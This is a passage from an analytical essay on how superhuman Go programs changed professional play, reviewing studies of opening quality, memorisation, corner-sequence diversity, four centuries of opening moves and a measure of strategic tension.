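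The evidence is fairly good for attachments to a single 3-4 stone, as in the Chinese opening, but much thinner for attachments to finished enclosures, which people often list among the changes AI brought. None of the twenty sequences in the 2019 count is described as an attachment to an enclosure. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect support. It found that professionals have played in contact with enemy stones slightly more often since 2016 than they did from 2000 to 2015, but this figure covers all kinds of contact, including ordinary fighting.

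AlphaGo's move 37 is a more famous precedent for these shoulder hits. Players would have rejected it because it pushed an opponent along the fourth line. *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026), an essay on how moves and words acquire new meanings, reports that within months professionals were experimenting with early plays on the fifth line, but it gives no count.

A shoulder hit against an enclosure built from a 4-4 stone appeared in one in 35 professional games in 2019 and about one in 25 in the later count, which makes it an ordinary move. It is not the same as AlphaGo's move 37, though, and without figures from before 2016, these counts don't show how much more common it became.

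Baker and Fan explain the reasoning behind one such move, an exchange in which AlphaGo makes White's position more solid and gets influence in return. They write that players usually avoid such exchanges because the loss is definite and the gain uncertain. AlphaGo was better than people at estimating the gain, so it could accept the loss.

### Leaving a joseki unfinished

Players used to complete a joseki. AlphaGo's shortened 3-3 invasion is one example of a more general habit of leaving patterns unfinished. Morse told Lantz that the main lesson from the programs was that players can stop any pattern early if something elsewhere is more valuable, and that they can start several patterns and choose later which to continue.

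In the Chinese opening, professionals changed Black's continuation after one corner sequence in 2016 and again in 2017. White approaches Black's stone at Q16 from O17, Black answers at Q14, White slides into the corner at R17, Black blocks at Q17 and White plays Q18. Until 2016, gennan writes, professionals seem to have agreed that Black should continue at P18. The version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol always chose R16 instead, and professionals copied it that year. In 2017 they began to leave the corner as it was and play at F3, on the other side of the board.

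Few players now follow a joseki to the end. One poster in *Common Basic Joseki List 2023* tried to update a list of common sequences using recent games but gave up because players completed very few of them move by move. Most corner play was a variation on some joseki, with the parts in a different order or missing.

Cerioli and colleagues come closest to measuring how much different parts of the board affect one another. They used KataGo to estimate who would end up owning each point, then added a stone at random and recorded which groups and contested areas shifted together. They repeated this many times to build a table of how strongly each part of the position depends on the others. They call the table's largest eigenvalue "tension". It is low when a player can settle each corner separately and high when one move affects several unsettled areas at once.

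Professional games since 2016 have consistently higher tension than games from 2000 to 2015, as one would expect if players leave more corners unsettled. But Cerioli and colleagues added up the average tension over the first 200 moves for the years 1980 to 2026 and found that it began rising around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then levelled off above the old figure.

They connect the start of the rise with early programs such as Crazy Stone. This is hard to believe, because those programs were no stronger than good amateurs, so professionals had little reason to imitate them. Something else must have started the rise, perhaps the aggressive style of the young Chinese and Korean players of the time, and AlphaGo then accelerated it.

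Cerioli and colleagues also found that professionals' moves now land slightly closer, on average, to the previous move. If players were abandoning local sequences more often, that distance should have increased. The average includes the middle game and endgame, where players may be fighting at closer range than before, so it doesn't rule out more frequent switching between areas in the first 50 moves. But it does suggest that professionals are selective about playing elsewhere, rather than doing so whenever possible.

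### Older ideas that survived

Professionals kept opening on the 4-4 point despite criticism of the move. In May 2017 Lin thought it too early to discard the 4-4 stone as a bad move, and later counts of invasions under 4-4 stones support him, because those invasions can only happen if opponents still open there. Professionals also kept playing the ordinary approach moves, although some players in 2017 had claimed that the invasion should always come first. Two-sided approaches to a 4-4 stone appeared in about one game in 17 in 2019. Beheim's measure of how fast the first two moves of the game change from year to year jumped in 2018 and soon fell back to its earlier level.

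AlphaGo Zero, the version that DeepMind described in October 2017, learned without any human games. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) says that it found all the corner sequences people used, then dropped some of them for new ones, which professionals now study. Joseki that the program found without copying people can't be just human habits, even if it later dropped them.

Professionals returned to a quiet diagonal move that Honinbo Shusaku, a Japanese master of the 19th century, liked to play in answer to an approach to his 3-4 stone. Later players thought it too slow once komi obliged Black to play more actively, but the programs rate it well. It appeared in one professional game in 17 in 2019 and in about one in 11 in the later count.

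Professionals don't always play the moves they know the programs recommend. According to Kirby, another participant in kvasir's thread, Redmond often says in his commentaries that AI rates some sequence higher but that he doesn't like playing that way. An advantage of two or three percentage points in win rate assumes perfect play afterwards, and a player may reasonably give it up for a position he understands.

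## Did professionals play better after AlphaGo?

Professionals have played better openings since about 2017, at least as measured by the Go programs researchers use to grade play. The evidence for improvement later in the game is much weaker. It is also hard to tell how much Go programs contributed, because nearly every professional gained access to them at about the same time.

Most of the evidence comes from three statistical studies. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) covers the longest period, from 1950 to 2021. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, an earlier paper by Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and Minkyung Kim, follows Korean professionals from two years before the Seoul match to four years after it. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues,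 2025), the final version of a study they first circulated in 2021, focuses on the first 30 moves and on differences between players.

### Grading a move

All three groups of researchers make the same basic comparison. A program takes a position from a real game and picks its own move, then estimates the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the player made. If Black's chance would be 52 percent after the program's move and is 49 percent after Black's own, Black's move lowered the estimated chance of winning by three percentage points.

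The researchers report the difference between a player's move and the program's in three ways. Shin and colleagues subtract it from 100 and call the result the Decision Quality Index, so Black's move scores 97 and a move as good as the program's scores 100. Shin, Kim and Kim use the difference itself, which they call the Human-AI Gap. Choi and colleagues average the difference over a player's 15 moves in the first 30 of a game and put a minus sign in front of the average.

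| | Games | Moves graded | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | Professional games, 1950–2021 | 5.86 million, from the first 60 moves of each game | KataGo |
| Shin, Kim and Kim | Korean professionals' games, January 2014–March 2020 | 1.36 million, from whole games | Leela Zero |
| Choi and colleagues | Major professional games, 2015–2019 | 749,190, the first 30 moves of each game | Leela Zero |

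Win rate ignores the size of a lead, so it is a poor measure of mistakes once a game is nearly decided. This matters less in the opening, when usually neither side is far ahead.

### Sixty-six flat years

Shin and colleagues took each player's median score for each year and estimated how much each year's scores differed from those in 1950, after allowing for differences between players. The estimates stay nearly flat until 2016 and then climb steeply, whereas the researchers had expected slow progress over the decades.

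In the Go forum thread *AI makes humans better*, Knotwilg translates a newspaper report with rough figures. The yearly value stayed between −0.2 and 0.2 until 2015, began to rise in 2016 and averaged 0.7 from 2018 to 2021. The newspaper calls these values of the index, but the index goes up to 100, so they must be differences from the 1950 level.

The profession as a whole may have improved between 1950 and 2016 even though these figures stayed nearly flat. The method compares players with themselves in other years, so it would miss a new generation that started out stronger than the last one and stayed that way. It also covers only the first 60 moves. The rise after 2016 is more convincing because the same comparison means that individual players improved during their careers, not just that better players replaced them.

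In the otherwise flat period, the quality of the first ten moves seems to have risen slightly in the 1980s and then fallen back. Shin and colleagues speculate that players may have found better openings and then dropped them because they had no way of knowing how good they were.

### New moves got better

The researchers also examined whether players had begun to leave familiar sequences earlier. In each game they found the first move that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in their database. They subtracted that move's number from 60 to get the Novelty Index, so a higher score means an earlier departure. A game whose first novel move is move 10, for example, scores 50. More than half of these novel moves come before move 10, and about 99 percent of games have had one by move 21.

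The index declined for decades, as one would expect, since a growing database makes it harder to play something unrecorded. It rose sharply after superhuman programs appeared. However, the index counts any new sequence of moves as novel, even if it reaches a familiar position.

To compare novel moves with ordinary ones, Shin and colleagues fitted this equation to all 5.86 million moves:

Decision Quality Index = 0.598 × After − 0.608 × Novel + 0.515 × (After × Novel) + adjustments for the player and the move number

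"After" is 1 if the player made the move after the arrival of superhuman programs and 0 otherwise. "Novel" is 1 for the move in each game that first departs from previously recorded games. The table shows the other cases relative to an ordinary move from the earlier period, which is set at zero.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary move | 0 | +0.598 | +0.598 |
| Novel move | −0.608 | +0.505 | +1.113 |
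| Shortfall of novel moves | 0.608 | 0.093 | −0.515 |

Before the programs appeared, a novel move was on average about 0.6 percentage points worse than an ordinary move at the same stage of the game. Afterwards, novel moves were still worse, but by less than 0.1 points, because they had improved nearly twice as much as ordinary ones.

The equation doesn't show that players improved *by* becoming more novel, although the paper's title suggests it. Only one of the 60 moves that the researchers examined in each game is novel. Based on the gains in the table, the average move improved by about 0.61 points, and it would still have improved by about 0.59 if novel moves hadn't improved at all.

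Novelty might have helped indirectly, because players who stop trusting the old patterns may look harder at every move, including ordinary ones. The study lists as an open question whether the programs caused the novelty and whether the novelty in turn improved the quality of play.

### Did players just memorise the answers?

If players had only memorized the programs' moves, their scores would rise without any improvement in judgement. Shin and colleagues ran five tests of this idea, three on quality and two on novelty.

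The researchers first removed every move that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40 percent of the total. The remaining moves had also improved after 2016, by a similar amount. A player who only reproduced the best move would not produce this pattern. But KataGo often rates several moves as almost equal, and a player may have memorised its second choice or another program's first choice. Such a move would not have been removed and would still score well.

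They also split the games into blocks of ten moves. Quality rose in moves 1 to 20, where memory could help most, and also in moves 21 to 50. By move 21, nearly every game had reached a whole-board position that had not appeared in any earlier recorded game.

This is good evidence that players weren't memorising whole games, but weaker evidence that they weren't memorising corner sequences. A player can meet a new full-board position at move 30 and still play a corner sequence learned at home, such as a long variation of the flying knife. Professionals have always learned joseki this way, and joseki can continue past move 20.

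For the third test, the researchers looked only at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's line. Memorizing that line should not help at that point, but these replies had improved too. Some may still have come from memory, because players also prepare for common mistakes. For example, anyone who studies a trap with a program will also study how to punish an opponent who falls into it.

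The tests on novelty gave similar results. Players made their first novel move earlier in the game even when that move was not KataGo's first choice. The researchers then generated 600,000 moves from games between programs and added them to the database as if they dated from just before the programs arrived. If professionals had been copying new sequences from programs, many of their "novel" moves should now have had a precedent, but the trend hardly changed. However, a professional's private study with a program could easily have covered sequences that never came up in the simulated games, so this test would catch only some of the copying.

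Shin and colleagues conclude that memorisation cannot be the only explanation, which seems right, but their tests don't show how large a part it played. Memorising and understanding may also be hard to separate, because a player who has looked at thousands of answers from Go programs will probably start to recognise good moves in positions he has never studied.

### Watching a program and questioning one

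AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol nineteen months before the release of Leela Zero. During that interval, players could see moves that AlphaGo had played, and afterwards they could run a superhuman program themselves. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* uses the interval to examine what players learned from.

Shin, Kim and Kim had the results of 30,995 games by 357 Korean professionals, but the moves survive for only some of them. On average, a move lowered the player's win rate by 3.5 percentage points. The average drop was smallest in the opening, grew towards the middle of the game, when players fight over groups of stones, and shrank again as players had fewer moves to choose from.

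The researchers drew this curve for three periods. The curve for March 2016 to October 2017 is barely below the one for the two years before the match. The curve for October 2017 to March 2020 is clearly lower in the first 50 moves but matches the pre-match curve from move 51 to move 140. When they followed the same players from month to month, they again found little change after AlphaGo's debut and a marked improvement once people could use open-source programs.

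They attribute the difference to whether players could see the program's "reasoning process". A record of an AlphaGo game shows only the move played in each position. Leela Zero, used with a viewer such as Lizzie, displays several candidate moves with a win rate for each, the expected continuation, and how much worse the user's preferred move would be.

The 3-3 invasion shows why this might matter. AlphaGo left out the last exchanges of the old joseki, and a professional who saw this in a game record would want to know what happens if White attacks the corner. The record contains the answer only if AlphaGo's opponent tried that attack. With Leela Zero, the professional can place the white stone, watch how Black lives, and then try a different attack. After an hour of this, he knows which nearby stones would change the result, and so when he can leave out the exchanges in his own games.

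The viewer shows "reasoning" only in a loose sense. It displays numbers and sequences of moves, and players have to work out the reasons for themselves.

The paper also says that professionals "did not modify their strategy" after watching AlphaGo, which is an overstatement. Professionals were already copying several of AlphaGo's opening moves in 2016 and 2017, but by Leela Zero's estimates they didn't yet play better, as one would expect if they had copied the moves without knowing when they work.

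More seriously, the study's comparison of the periods can't show which features of the free Go programs helped players. For the first nine months after the Seoul match, players had only a few AlphaGo games to learn from. The free programs that arrived later gave them win rates, alternative lines, unlimited examples and criticism of their own games, all at once.

In Knotwilg's thread, an American amateur who posts as jeromie makes a good case for criticism as the explanation. A player who tries a new idea and loses can now find out the same evening whether the idea was to blame, so a good idea doesn't disappear because of one loss. Knotwilg adds that amateurs had never before had instant, free and unlimited advice at a professional's level, but says he can't tell whether the same explanation holds for professionals, who at least had strong colleagues to ask.

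### Conscripts as a comparison group

South Korean men, including Go professionals, have to serve in the military for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. While serving, a player could enter at most one tournament a month, and he had little time to study and no powerful computer. Shin, Kim and Kim therefore compared other players with those who were serving when the programs appeared and had no access to them for at least six months.

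The conscripts did not improve. After the open-source programs came out, the average win probability lost per move fell by 0.278 percentage points more among players with access than among the conscripts, with a standard error of 0.094, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Between AlphaGo's debut and the release of those programs, the difference was 0.076 points, with a standard error of 0.133.

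The smaller figure's margin of error includes both zero effect and 0.278, so the comparison with conscripts doesn't establish that players learned less in the earlier period. It does support the claim that access to a program helped in the later period.

Soldiers also miss out on league games, study groups and sleep, and any of these might have held them back. The researchers therefore checked players who served in 2015, before any superhuman program was available, and found no significant effect of military service on the quality of their moves. This sample was small, so they could have missed a modest effect. Even so, the conscripts are the best evidence in the three studies that programs caused the improvement, because the army decided who went without them, and its reasons were unrelated to Go.

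### Openings, errors and age

Choi and colleagues date the change to February 2017, when an update gave Leela, the predecessor of Leela Zero, a method like AlphaGo's. Before then, each of a professional's first 30 moves lowered their chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points. Afterwards, the average drop was 0.756 points smaller, a reduction of about 30 percent.

This average hides a gradual improvement. Allowing the trend to change in 2017 gives a gain of only about 0.2 points in the first full quarter after the update, growing to about 1.3 points by the end of 2019. These results fit quite well with those of Shin, Kim and Kim, who use a starting date eight months later, since play did not improve suddenly at either date.

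Players also chose the move Leela Zero ranked first more often after the update. Players may not use a program during a professional game, so they must have learned something beforehand.

Choi and colleagues say that players improved mainly by making fewer serious mistakes. They count a move as an error if it leaves the player's win rate at least ten percentage points lower than it was after their previous move. Errors in the opening fell by about a third, from roughly one every six games to one every nine. The largest single drop in a game shrank by 1.43 points, or 22 percent.

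The paper's reported gain of 0.756 points on each of 15 moves adds up to more than 11 points a game. The reduction in the size of the worst mistake accounts for about an eighth of that, and ten-point errors were already rare. Most of the improvement must have come from many slightly better moves, which seems more like a change in general judgement, or in the standard patterns, than an end to blunders.

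Younger players gained more. Choi and colleagues divided the professionals at the median age in February 2017, which was about 27. The younger half improved by 0.2 points a move more than the older half, after adjustments for the player, the opponent and the date. The gap between the two halves had not been growing in 2015 and 2016. When the researchers split the players into three age groups, the youngest gained the most and the oldest the least.

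Weaker players also gained a little more than the strongest. The loss from a move fell by up to 49 percent among the lowest-ranked professionals and by up to 45 percent among the top tenth, so even top players had a good deal to learn about the opening.

Individual performances vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 1.07 points, which is larger than the whole average gain, so these averages don't mean that today's weakest professionals would beat the champions of 2015. The narrow band around the trend in the paper's graph shows the uncertainty of the average, not the range of players.

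### From better moves to more wins

Win rates and ratings can't measure improvement shared by all players, because they compare players only with their contemporaries. Choi and colleagues therefore looked at games between the two age groups. The younger players won 53.1 percent of these games in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5 percent from 2017 to 2019.

Much of that rise probably has nothing to do with programs. The study grouped players by their age in 2017 and kept the groups fixed, so a boy of 15 at the start of the data was 19 or 20 by the end, while a man of 45 was nearly 50. Young players usually get stronger in those years and older ones decline. After adjustments for rank, opponent and date, the gain shrank to 2.4 percentage points. Better opening moves accounted for about a fifth of it.

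The same analysis gives a rough estimate of how much a better opening helps. Players whose opening moves were one percentage point better on average won 2.6 percentage points more often. Going by Leela Zero's evaluations, gaining one point on each of 15 moves should raise the chance of winning by about 15 points, so most of that advantage did not show up in the results.

Part of the explanation is that players' mistakes in the middle of the game are larger than their advantage from the opening. The 2.6 figure may also be too low, because in a quiet, well-known opening both players score well and neither gets ahead. But if it is about right, the improvement in a typical professional's opening play between 2015 and 2019 would, by itself, have won him only two or three more games in a hundred against his 2015 self.

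### The middle of the game

The studies find little improvement after about move 50. Shin, Kim and Kim found none between moves 51 and 140. When Choi and colleagues extended their comparison of younger and older players from the first 30 moves to the first 180, the younger players' extra gain fell from 0.203 points a move to 0.050. Most of that fall comes from averaging the early gain over more moves. With no extra gain after move 30, the average over 180 moves would have been 0.034, so the younger players seem to have gained a little more than the older ones in the later moves too, perhaps 0.02 points a move.

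Programs probably help players most in the opening, where the same corner positions recur and players can use what they studied at home.

Professionals may also have improved in ways that these averages miss. Cerioli and colleagues found that positions since 2016 have had more unsettled areas affecting one another. They also found that, in positions where the outcome was still open, human error rates rose steadily into the late middle game as fights accumulated. If today's professionals reach harder positions than their predecessors did and make mistakes of the same size in them, they have got better at fighting. This is a guess, because none of the three studies adjusts for the difficulty of a position.

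### How good is the case that programs did it?

The simplest argument that the programs improved professional play is the timing. The quality of play was flat for decades, and Choi and colleagues found at most a very slight upward trend in the two years before the programs appeared. Quality then rose within a couple of years of the first superhuman program, in the part of the game where professionals say they copied programs most. A gradual change, such as better coaching or more online practice, is unlikely to have shifted the trend at the same point.

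Timing alone can't rule out another cause in 2017, and Choi and colleagues admit that they have no clean control group. They don't know which players used a program or how much. They argue that their comparisons between age groups should, if anything, understate the effect, because older players used programs too. That holds only if the age groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. They had done so in 2015 and 2016, which is reassuring, but two years is a short time.

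A comparison between countries supports the same conclusion. In their 2021 draft, Choi and colleagues reasoned that Japanese professionals had less exposure to the programs than Chinese and Korean ones, because AlphaGo never played a match in Japan and the Japanese searched for its name on Google far less. Average quality of play in the three countries was similar before 2017. Afterwards, the Chinese and Koreans improved by between 0.23 and 0.32 points a move more than the Japanese. However, the general public's search interest is a crude guide to how professionals were studying.

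The researchers also checked whether any computer opponent would have had the same effect as AlphaGo. They found no improvement after a new version of the older program Crazy Stone came out in 2015, but this isn't a demanding test because Crazy Stone was much weaker than any professional. Opening moves also got no better in the years after 2008, when professionals' style began to change, according to Cerioli and colleagues.

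A harder objection is that players study with programs, and a program then scores their moves. If Leela Zero and KataGo rated one opening above an equally good one, and the higher-rated opening became fashionable among professionals, their scores would rise even though their play hadn't improved. In Knotwilg's thread, a player called gowan argues that programs have flaws and so can't have disproved the old ways. Kirby replies that "disproved" is too strong, but that the programs' ability to beat everyone is very good evidence that they play better moves.

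Kirby's point is a fair answer to doubts about the programs' strength, but it doesn't quite settle whether their best moves are also best for people, who have to find the follow-up themselves. A move that leads to a difficult fight may have the highest win rate for KataGo and still be a poor choice for a tired professional with a minute on the clock.

Shin, Kim and Kim offer two checks on their measure, but neither helps much here. In September 2020 a 13-year-old professional secretly used a program in an online tournament game, and confessed that November. Her moves in that game lost an average of 1.02 points each, compared with 2.35 in her 51 other games. This confirms only that the measure detects moves that come from a program, which was not in dispute.

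They also found that winners' moves reduced their win rate by less than losers' moves did, 3.43 points against 3.88. But any program whose estimates eventually agree with the result would show such a difference, because the two sides start with roughly equal chances and the loser must give away more win rate during the game.

Choi and colleagues provide better evidence by linking good opening moves to winning. They graded only the first 30 moves, when the result was still far off, and players with higher grades won more often. The programs' evaluations of openings therefore apply to games between people, though apparently much less strongly.

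Many tournaments moved online when the pandemic began in 2020. Cheating is easier online, so the move could have raised some scores at the end of the data that Shin and colleagues used. It can't explain the whole rise, because Choi and colleagues' data ended at the end of 2019 and Shin, Kim and Kim's in March 2020, and both groups still found an improvement.

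## Did professional play become more inventive or more uniform?

Professionals now choose from a much narrower range of corner sequences than they did before 2017, but their games as a whole diverge from previously recorded games earlier. Players complain about the narrow range, while the best-known study of professional openings reports the earlier divergence, so the two accounts can seem to contradict each other.

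### What players say

Many players told MIT Technology Review that the first 50 moves of a game are often identical to a program's suggestions, according to a February 2026 article that Fanatical Futurist (2026) reposted. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, a March 2026 summary, adds that many players and fans find the new openings repetitive. Less than six years after AlphaGo appeared, the Chinese newspaper Global Times had already warned that players who learn from programs tend to play alike, and that a good memory would soon be the key to winning. The Korean professional Hajin Lee made the same complaint about personal style, writing, "Today, everyone is trying to imitate the ai style" (quoted in Nordic Go Dojo's *Impact of Go AI on the Professional Go World*).

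Zhou Ruiyang had said nearly the opposite in April 2017. He told Google DeepMind (2017) that AlphaGo made players feel freer and that everyone was now trying styles nobody had tried before. Shin and colleagues use the Novelty Index to measure how early a game departs from every recorded sequence. The index rose sharply once superhuman programs appeared, which supports Zhou's account.

Zhou spoke two months after Leela became the first public program with a method like AlphaGo's, whereas the complaints came after professionals had studied with such programs for years. Perhaps players experimented at first and then settled on the moves the programs rated highest. But the difference in timing can't explain everything, because counts of corner sequences from the same years as the Novelty Index show a rapid loss of variety.

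### How new games can be alike

In *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, a 2026 review of research on creative work with AI, Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues argue that people often confuse novelty with diversity. Novelty is how much a single work differs from earlier ones, and diversity is how much the works in a set differ from each other. In one experiment they cite, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, and nine of the participants who had help from ChatGPT independently called their toy a "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The name was presumably new to each of them, but the repetition made the collection of ideas less diverse.

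The same thing can happen in Go. In the invented games below, K, L, M and N are single moves in different parts of the board, and P, Q, R, S and X are corner sequences of four moves each. Old records contain games that begin K–L and continue with P, Q, R or S. They also contain games that begin K–M, K–N and K–L–M, but nobody has played X or even its first move.

| Game | Period | Opening | First unrecorded move |
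|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before programs | K, L, then P | Move 7 |
| 2 | Before programs | K, L, then Q | Move 7 |
| 3 | Before programs | K, L, then R | Move 7 |
| 4 | Before programs | K, L, then S | Move 7 |
| 5 | After programs | K, L, then X | Move 3 |
| 6 | After programs | K, M, then X | Move 3 |
| 7 | After programs | K, N, then X | Move 3 |
| 8 | After programs | K, L, M, then X | Move 4 |

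The average Novelty Index, which is 60 minus the number of the first unrecorded move, rises from 53 to 56.75, while the number of different corner sequences falls from four to one. Game 6, for example, is new compared with the old records, but it has the same corner sequence as games 5, 7 and 8.

Game 6 still counts as novel after game 5 because X appears in a different whole-board position. A ninth game that copied game 5's first six moves would score no better than the old games, since game 5 would already be on record. The rise Shin and colleagues measured therefore suggests that professionals haven't been copying whole openings from each other.

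### Corner sequences

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), the team that graded professionals' first 30 moves, measured diversity in the corners directly in *The dual edges of AI*. They recorded the first eight moves in a corner, provided that the two players alternated there, and collected 80,952 sequences from 52,507 games played from 2003 to 2021. They then calculated each sequence's share of the year's total.

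One of their measures of concentration is the combined share of the four most common sequences. The other is the sum of the squares of every sequence's share, an index that economists use to judge whether a few companies dominate a market. If 200 sequences were equally common, each would have a share of 0.005 and the index would be 200 × 0.005², or 0.005. With 20 equally common sequences, it would be 0.05.

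| | Before public programs | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the four most common sequences | 8–13% | Up to 37% |
| Concentration index | About 0.005 | About 0.05 |
| Equally common sequences that would give this index | About 200 | About 20 |
| Share of the leading new sequence | Almost 0% | Up to 18.7% |

By this standard, the variety of corner play shrank to about a tenth of its earlier level. Much of the change comes from a single sequence, since a share of 18.7 percent contributes 0.035 to the index by itself. The measures had been low and stable for about 15 years before the release of the first public program of the new kind in February 2017, and they rose almost immediately afterward. The study by Choi and colleagues has no comparison group, but it is hard to think of another cause for such a sudden change.

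The strongest players' openings became the most uniform. Among the top tenth of professionals, the ten most common corner sequences of 2021 rose from 4.02 percent of all corner sequences in 2003 to 66.8 percent in 2021. Among the bottom tenth, they rose from 2.48 to 52.6 percent. Before 2017, the two groups' play was about equally varied. Choi and colleagues think that top players are better at working out why a program's sequence is good and how to continue after it, so they can learn more from it. Top players may also have less choice, because their opponents are better prepared to punish an inferior sequence.

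Players also spent less time on these sequences than before and more on the later stages of the game, as one would expect if they had prepared the corners at home.

The study identifies corner sequences by their first eight moves, so it counts the old 3-3 invasion and AlphaGo's shortened version, which begin with the same eight, as one sequence. It also leaves out corners where one player played elsewhere and the other made two moves in a row, although playing elsewhere was one of the habits that professionals learned from programs. Two games with the same first eight moves can also lead to very different fights, as they do in the flying knife. So variety has fallen at the start of corner sequences, but the loss may be smaller by the end.

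Professionals' growing agreement with KataGo in the opening, which *PGD* records, is less direct evidence of uniformity. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes an analysis of human games from the last 300 years, in which a program similar to AlphaGo Zero agreed with the players more and more often. The increase became steep in 2017, but players had evidently been moving towards the programs' choices long before they could consult one, presumably because they were improving.

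### Four centuries of first moves

Beheim, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, analysed 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024, excluding handicap games. His main measures use only the first two moves, Black's first and White's reply.

Allowing for the symmetry of the board, there are 16,902 ways to play those two moves. Players in the database used only 256 of them, and eight account for 90 percent of the games. A plain count of openings would give an opening that one person tried once the same weight as one that thousands of people play. Beheim therefore uses Shannon diversity, which weights openings by how common they are:

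Diversity = exp(−Σ *p* log *p*), where *p* is each opening's share of the games

The result is an effective number of openings. Two openings with 50 percent each give a diversity of 2, while a 90 to 10 split gives only 1.38, since most games use the same opening. The figure for the whole database is 11.1. Beheim drew 100 games at random from each period, repeated this 100 times and averaged the results, so that years wouldn't seem more diverse just because more of their games survive.

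To measure how fast openings change, he uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence between one period and the next. It compares the openings' shares of games in each period with the average of the two periods, and it is zero if no share has changed. If one opening falls from 60 to 40 percent while another rises from 40 to 60, diversity stays the same because the split is still 60–40, but the divergence is above zero.

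Beheim divides the history into six eras:

| Era | Years | Games | The first two moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Modern | 1600–1867 | 2,930 | A few Japanese openings last for centuries |
| Imperial | 1868–1945 | 5,886 | Players try many new openings, above all in the early 1930s |
| Cold War | 1946–1972 | 6,134 | Most of those experiments die out |
| International | 1973–1991 | 15,330 | Diversity recovers and peaks in the early 1980s |
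| Internet | 1992–2015 | 56,509 | Diversity falls to low points in 1996 and 2012 |
| Superhuman AI | 2016–2024 | 31,559 | Diversity rises moderately; divergence jumps in 2018 and falls back |

Professional openings began to grow less varied well before AlphaGo. Around 1985, it suddenly became popular for Black to open on a 4-4 point and White to reply on the neighbouring 4-4 point, which displaced many rarer openings. The least varied year since then was 2012, when no program could yet beat a professional without a handicap. After 2016, the first two moves became a little more varied, if anything. Beheim calls the effect of AI modest and short-lived, which is accurate when it is compared with the changes of the 1930s.

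Beheim connects diversity with the number of players. Diversity was low when there were few players, rose as their number grew, and then fell as it kept growing. It peaked in the early 1980s, when the Go world was about half its present size. Beheim also used game records to identify groups of players who mostly played each other. As diversity fell, many small groups gave way to a few large ones. A small group can keep playing an unusual opening because its members don't immediately hear what everyone else thinks of it, whereas players in a large, well-connected group quickly agree on what works and drop the rest.

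This is plausible and fits experiments on how groups solve problems. But the number of players, international tournaments, online play and databases of games all grew over the same decades, so we can't tell from the curve which of them reduced the variety. Youngblood and colleagues conclude that anyone who blames AI for uniform openings has to separate the programs' effect from that of the networks through which players heard about them.

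### What two moves leave out

Go players had objections when Beheim circulated his paper as a preprint. In the forum thread *Visualizing go openings* (2025), an Australian amateur 3 dan praised the project but wished that Beheim had worked with an expert player. The poster mainly complained that the analysis missed the rapid growth in new variations after the 3-3 invasion and players' greater willingness to sacrifice stones or play elsewhere.

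The table shows which measures could have detected the invasion. For comparison, Ke Jie's earliest invasion in the spring of 2017 came at move 6.

| Measure | Moves it uses | Could it detect the early 3-3 invasion? |
|---|---|---|
| Beheim's diversity and divergence | 1 and 2 | No |
| Beheim's supplementary divergence | 3 to 5 | No, or hardly ever |
| Beheim's diagrams of common openings | The first 7 | Only the very earliest, and only if common |
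| Beheim's map of similar games | The first 50 | Partly |
| Corner concentration (Choi and colleagues) | The first 8 in a corner | Yes |
| Novelty Index (Shin and colleagues) | The first 60 | Yes, when it creates a new sequence |

The same poster pointed out that Beheim's categories can separate identical positions. Suppose Black takes the upper right corner, White the upper left, and Black the lower right. In another game, Black makes the same moves but White takes the lower left. The two boards are mirror images, but Beheim puts the games in different families because White's first move was different. If players changed only their preferred order of moves, his measures could register a change of opening.

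Another poster criticised the map of similar games, which Beheim uses to justify relying on the first two moves. To make it, he listed each game's first 50 moves and counted the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into another. Games that started with the same two moves tended to be close together on the map, and he took this as a sign that those moves shape the rest of the opening. The poster suspected that the method would give a similar result for almost any board game. Every game starts from the same empty board, so the first moves always line up in the comparison. But the method would miss most of the similarity between two games if the same corner sequence started at move 9 in one and move 23 in the other, or was played in a different corner.

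This poster also suggested better tests. One was to find common local patterns wherever they occur and track how players continue them, which is close to what Choi and colleagues published a few days later. Another, which nobody in the thread had tried, was to train a neural network on the games of one era and measure how badly it predicts the moves of the next.

Kvasir partly defended Beheim. He argued that players often choose their first few moves out of habit and copy them from each other, so these moves may be a good place to study how a culture changes. They also occur in every game, whereas a change in one joseki may mean little if the rest of the board was always different. But he too wondered why Beheim had stopped at two moves.

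The published version acknowledges feedback from the forum's members and changes one phrase in the abstract. The preprint said that AI caused only a modest, short-lived disruption in "opening move diversity", while the final text refers to the distribution of opening moves. The new wording is more accurate, because the openings people played changed briefly but their diversity didn't fall. However, the main measures still use only two moves, and one of the paper's headings says that AI's impact on opening theory is relatively small. Beheim's data support the narrower claim that professionals still begin on much the same points. The corner counts show how much the moves immediately after those have changed.

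### Strategic tension

Cerioli and colleagues studied how much the parts of a position depend on each other, which neither novelty nor diversity covers. Their measure, tension, is high when several areas are unsettled at once.

Cerioli and colleagues treat each position as a network. Its nodes are the connected groups of stones and the contested areas, which are patches of empty points that KataGo doesn't firmly assign to either side. They estimate how closely two nodes are linked by adding an extra stone at random, several times over. The strength of the link between nodes *i* and *j* is

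*w* = *F*(*d*) × |average of Δ*ᵢ*Δ*ⱼ*| × √(*EᵢEⱼ*) / 19

Here Δ is the change in a node's expected ownership after the extra stone, so the middle term is large if the two nodes regularly change together. *F*(*d*) weakens the link as the distance *d* between the nodes grows. *E* gives more weight to large contested areas and, in links between two groups, to groups that are close to capture. The number 19 is the width of the board.

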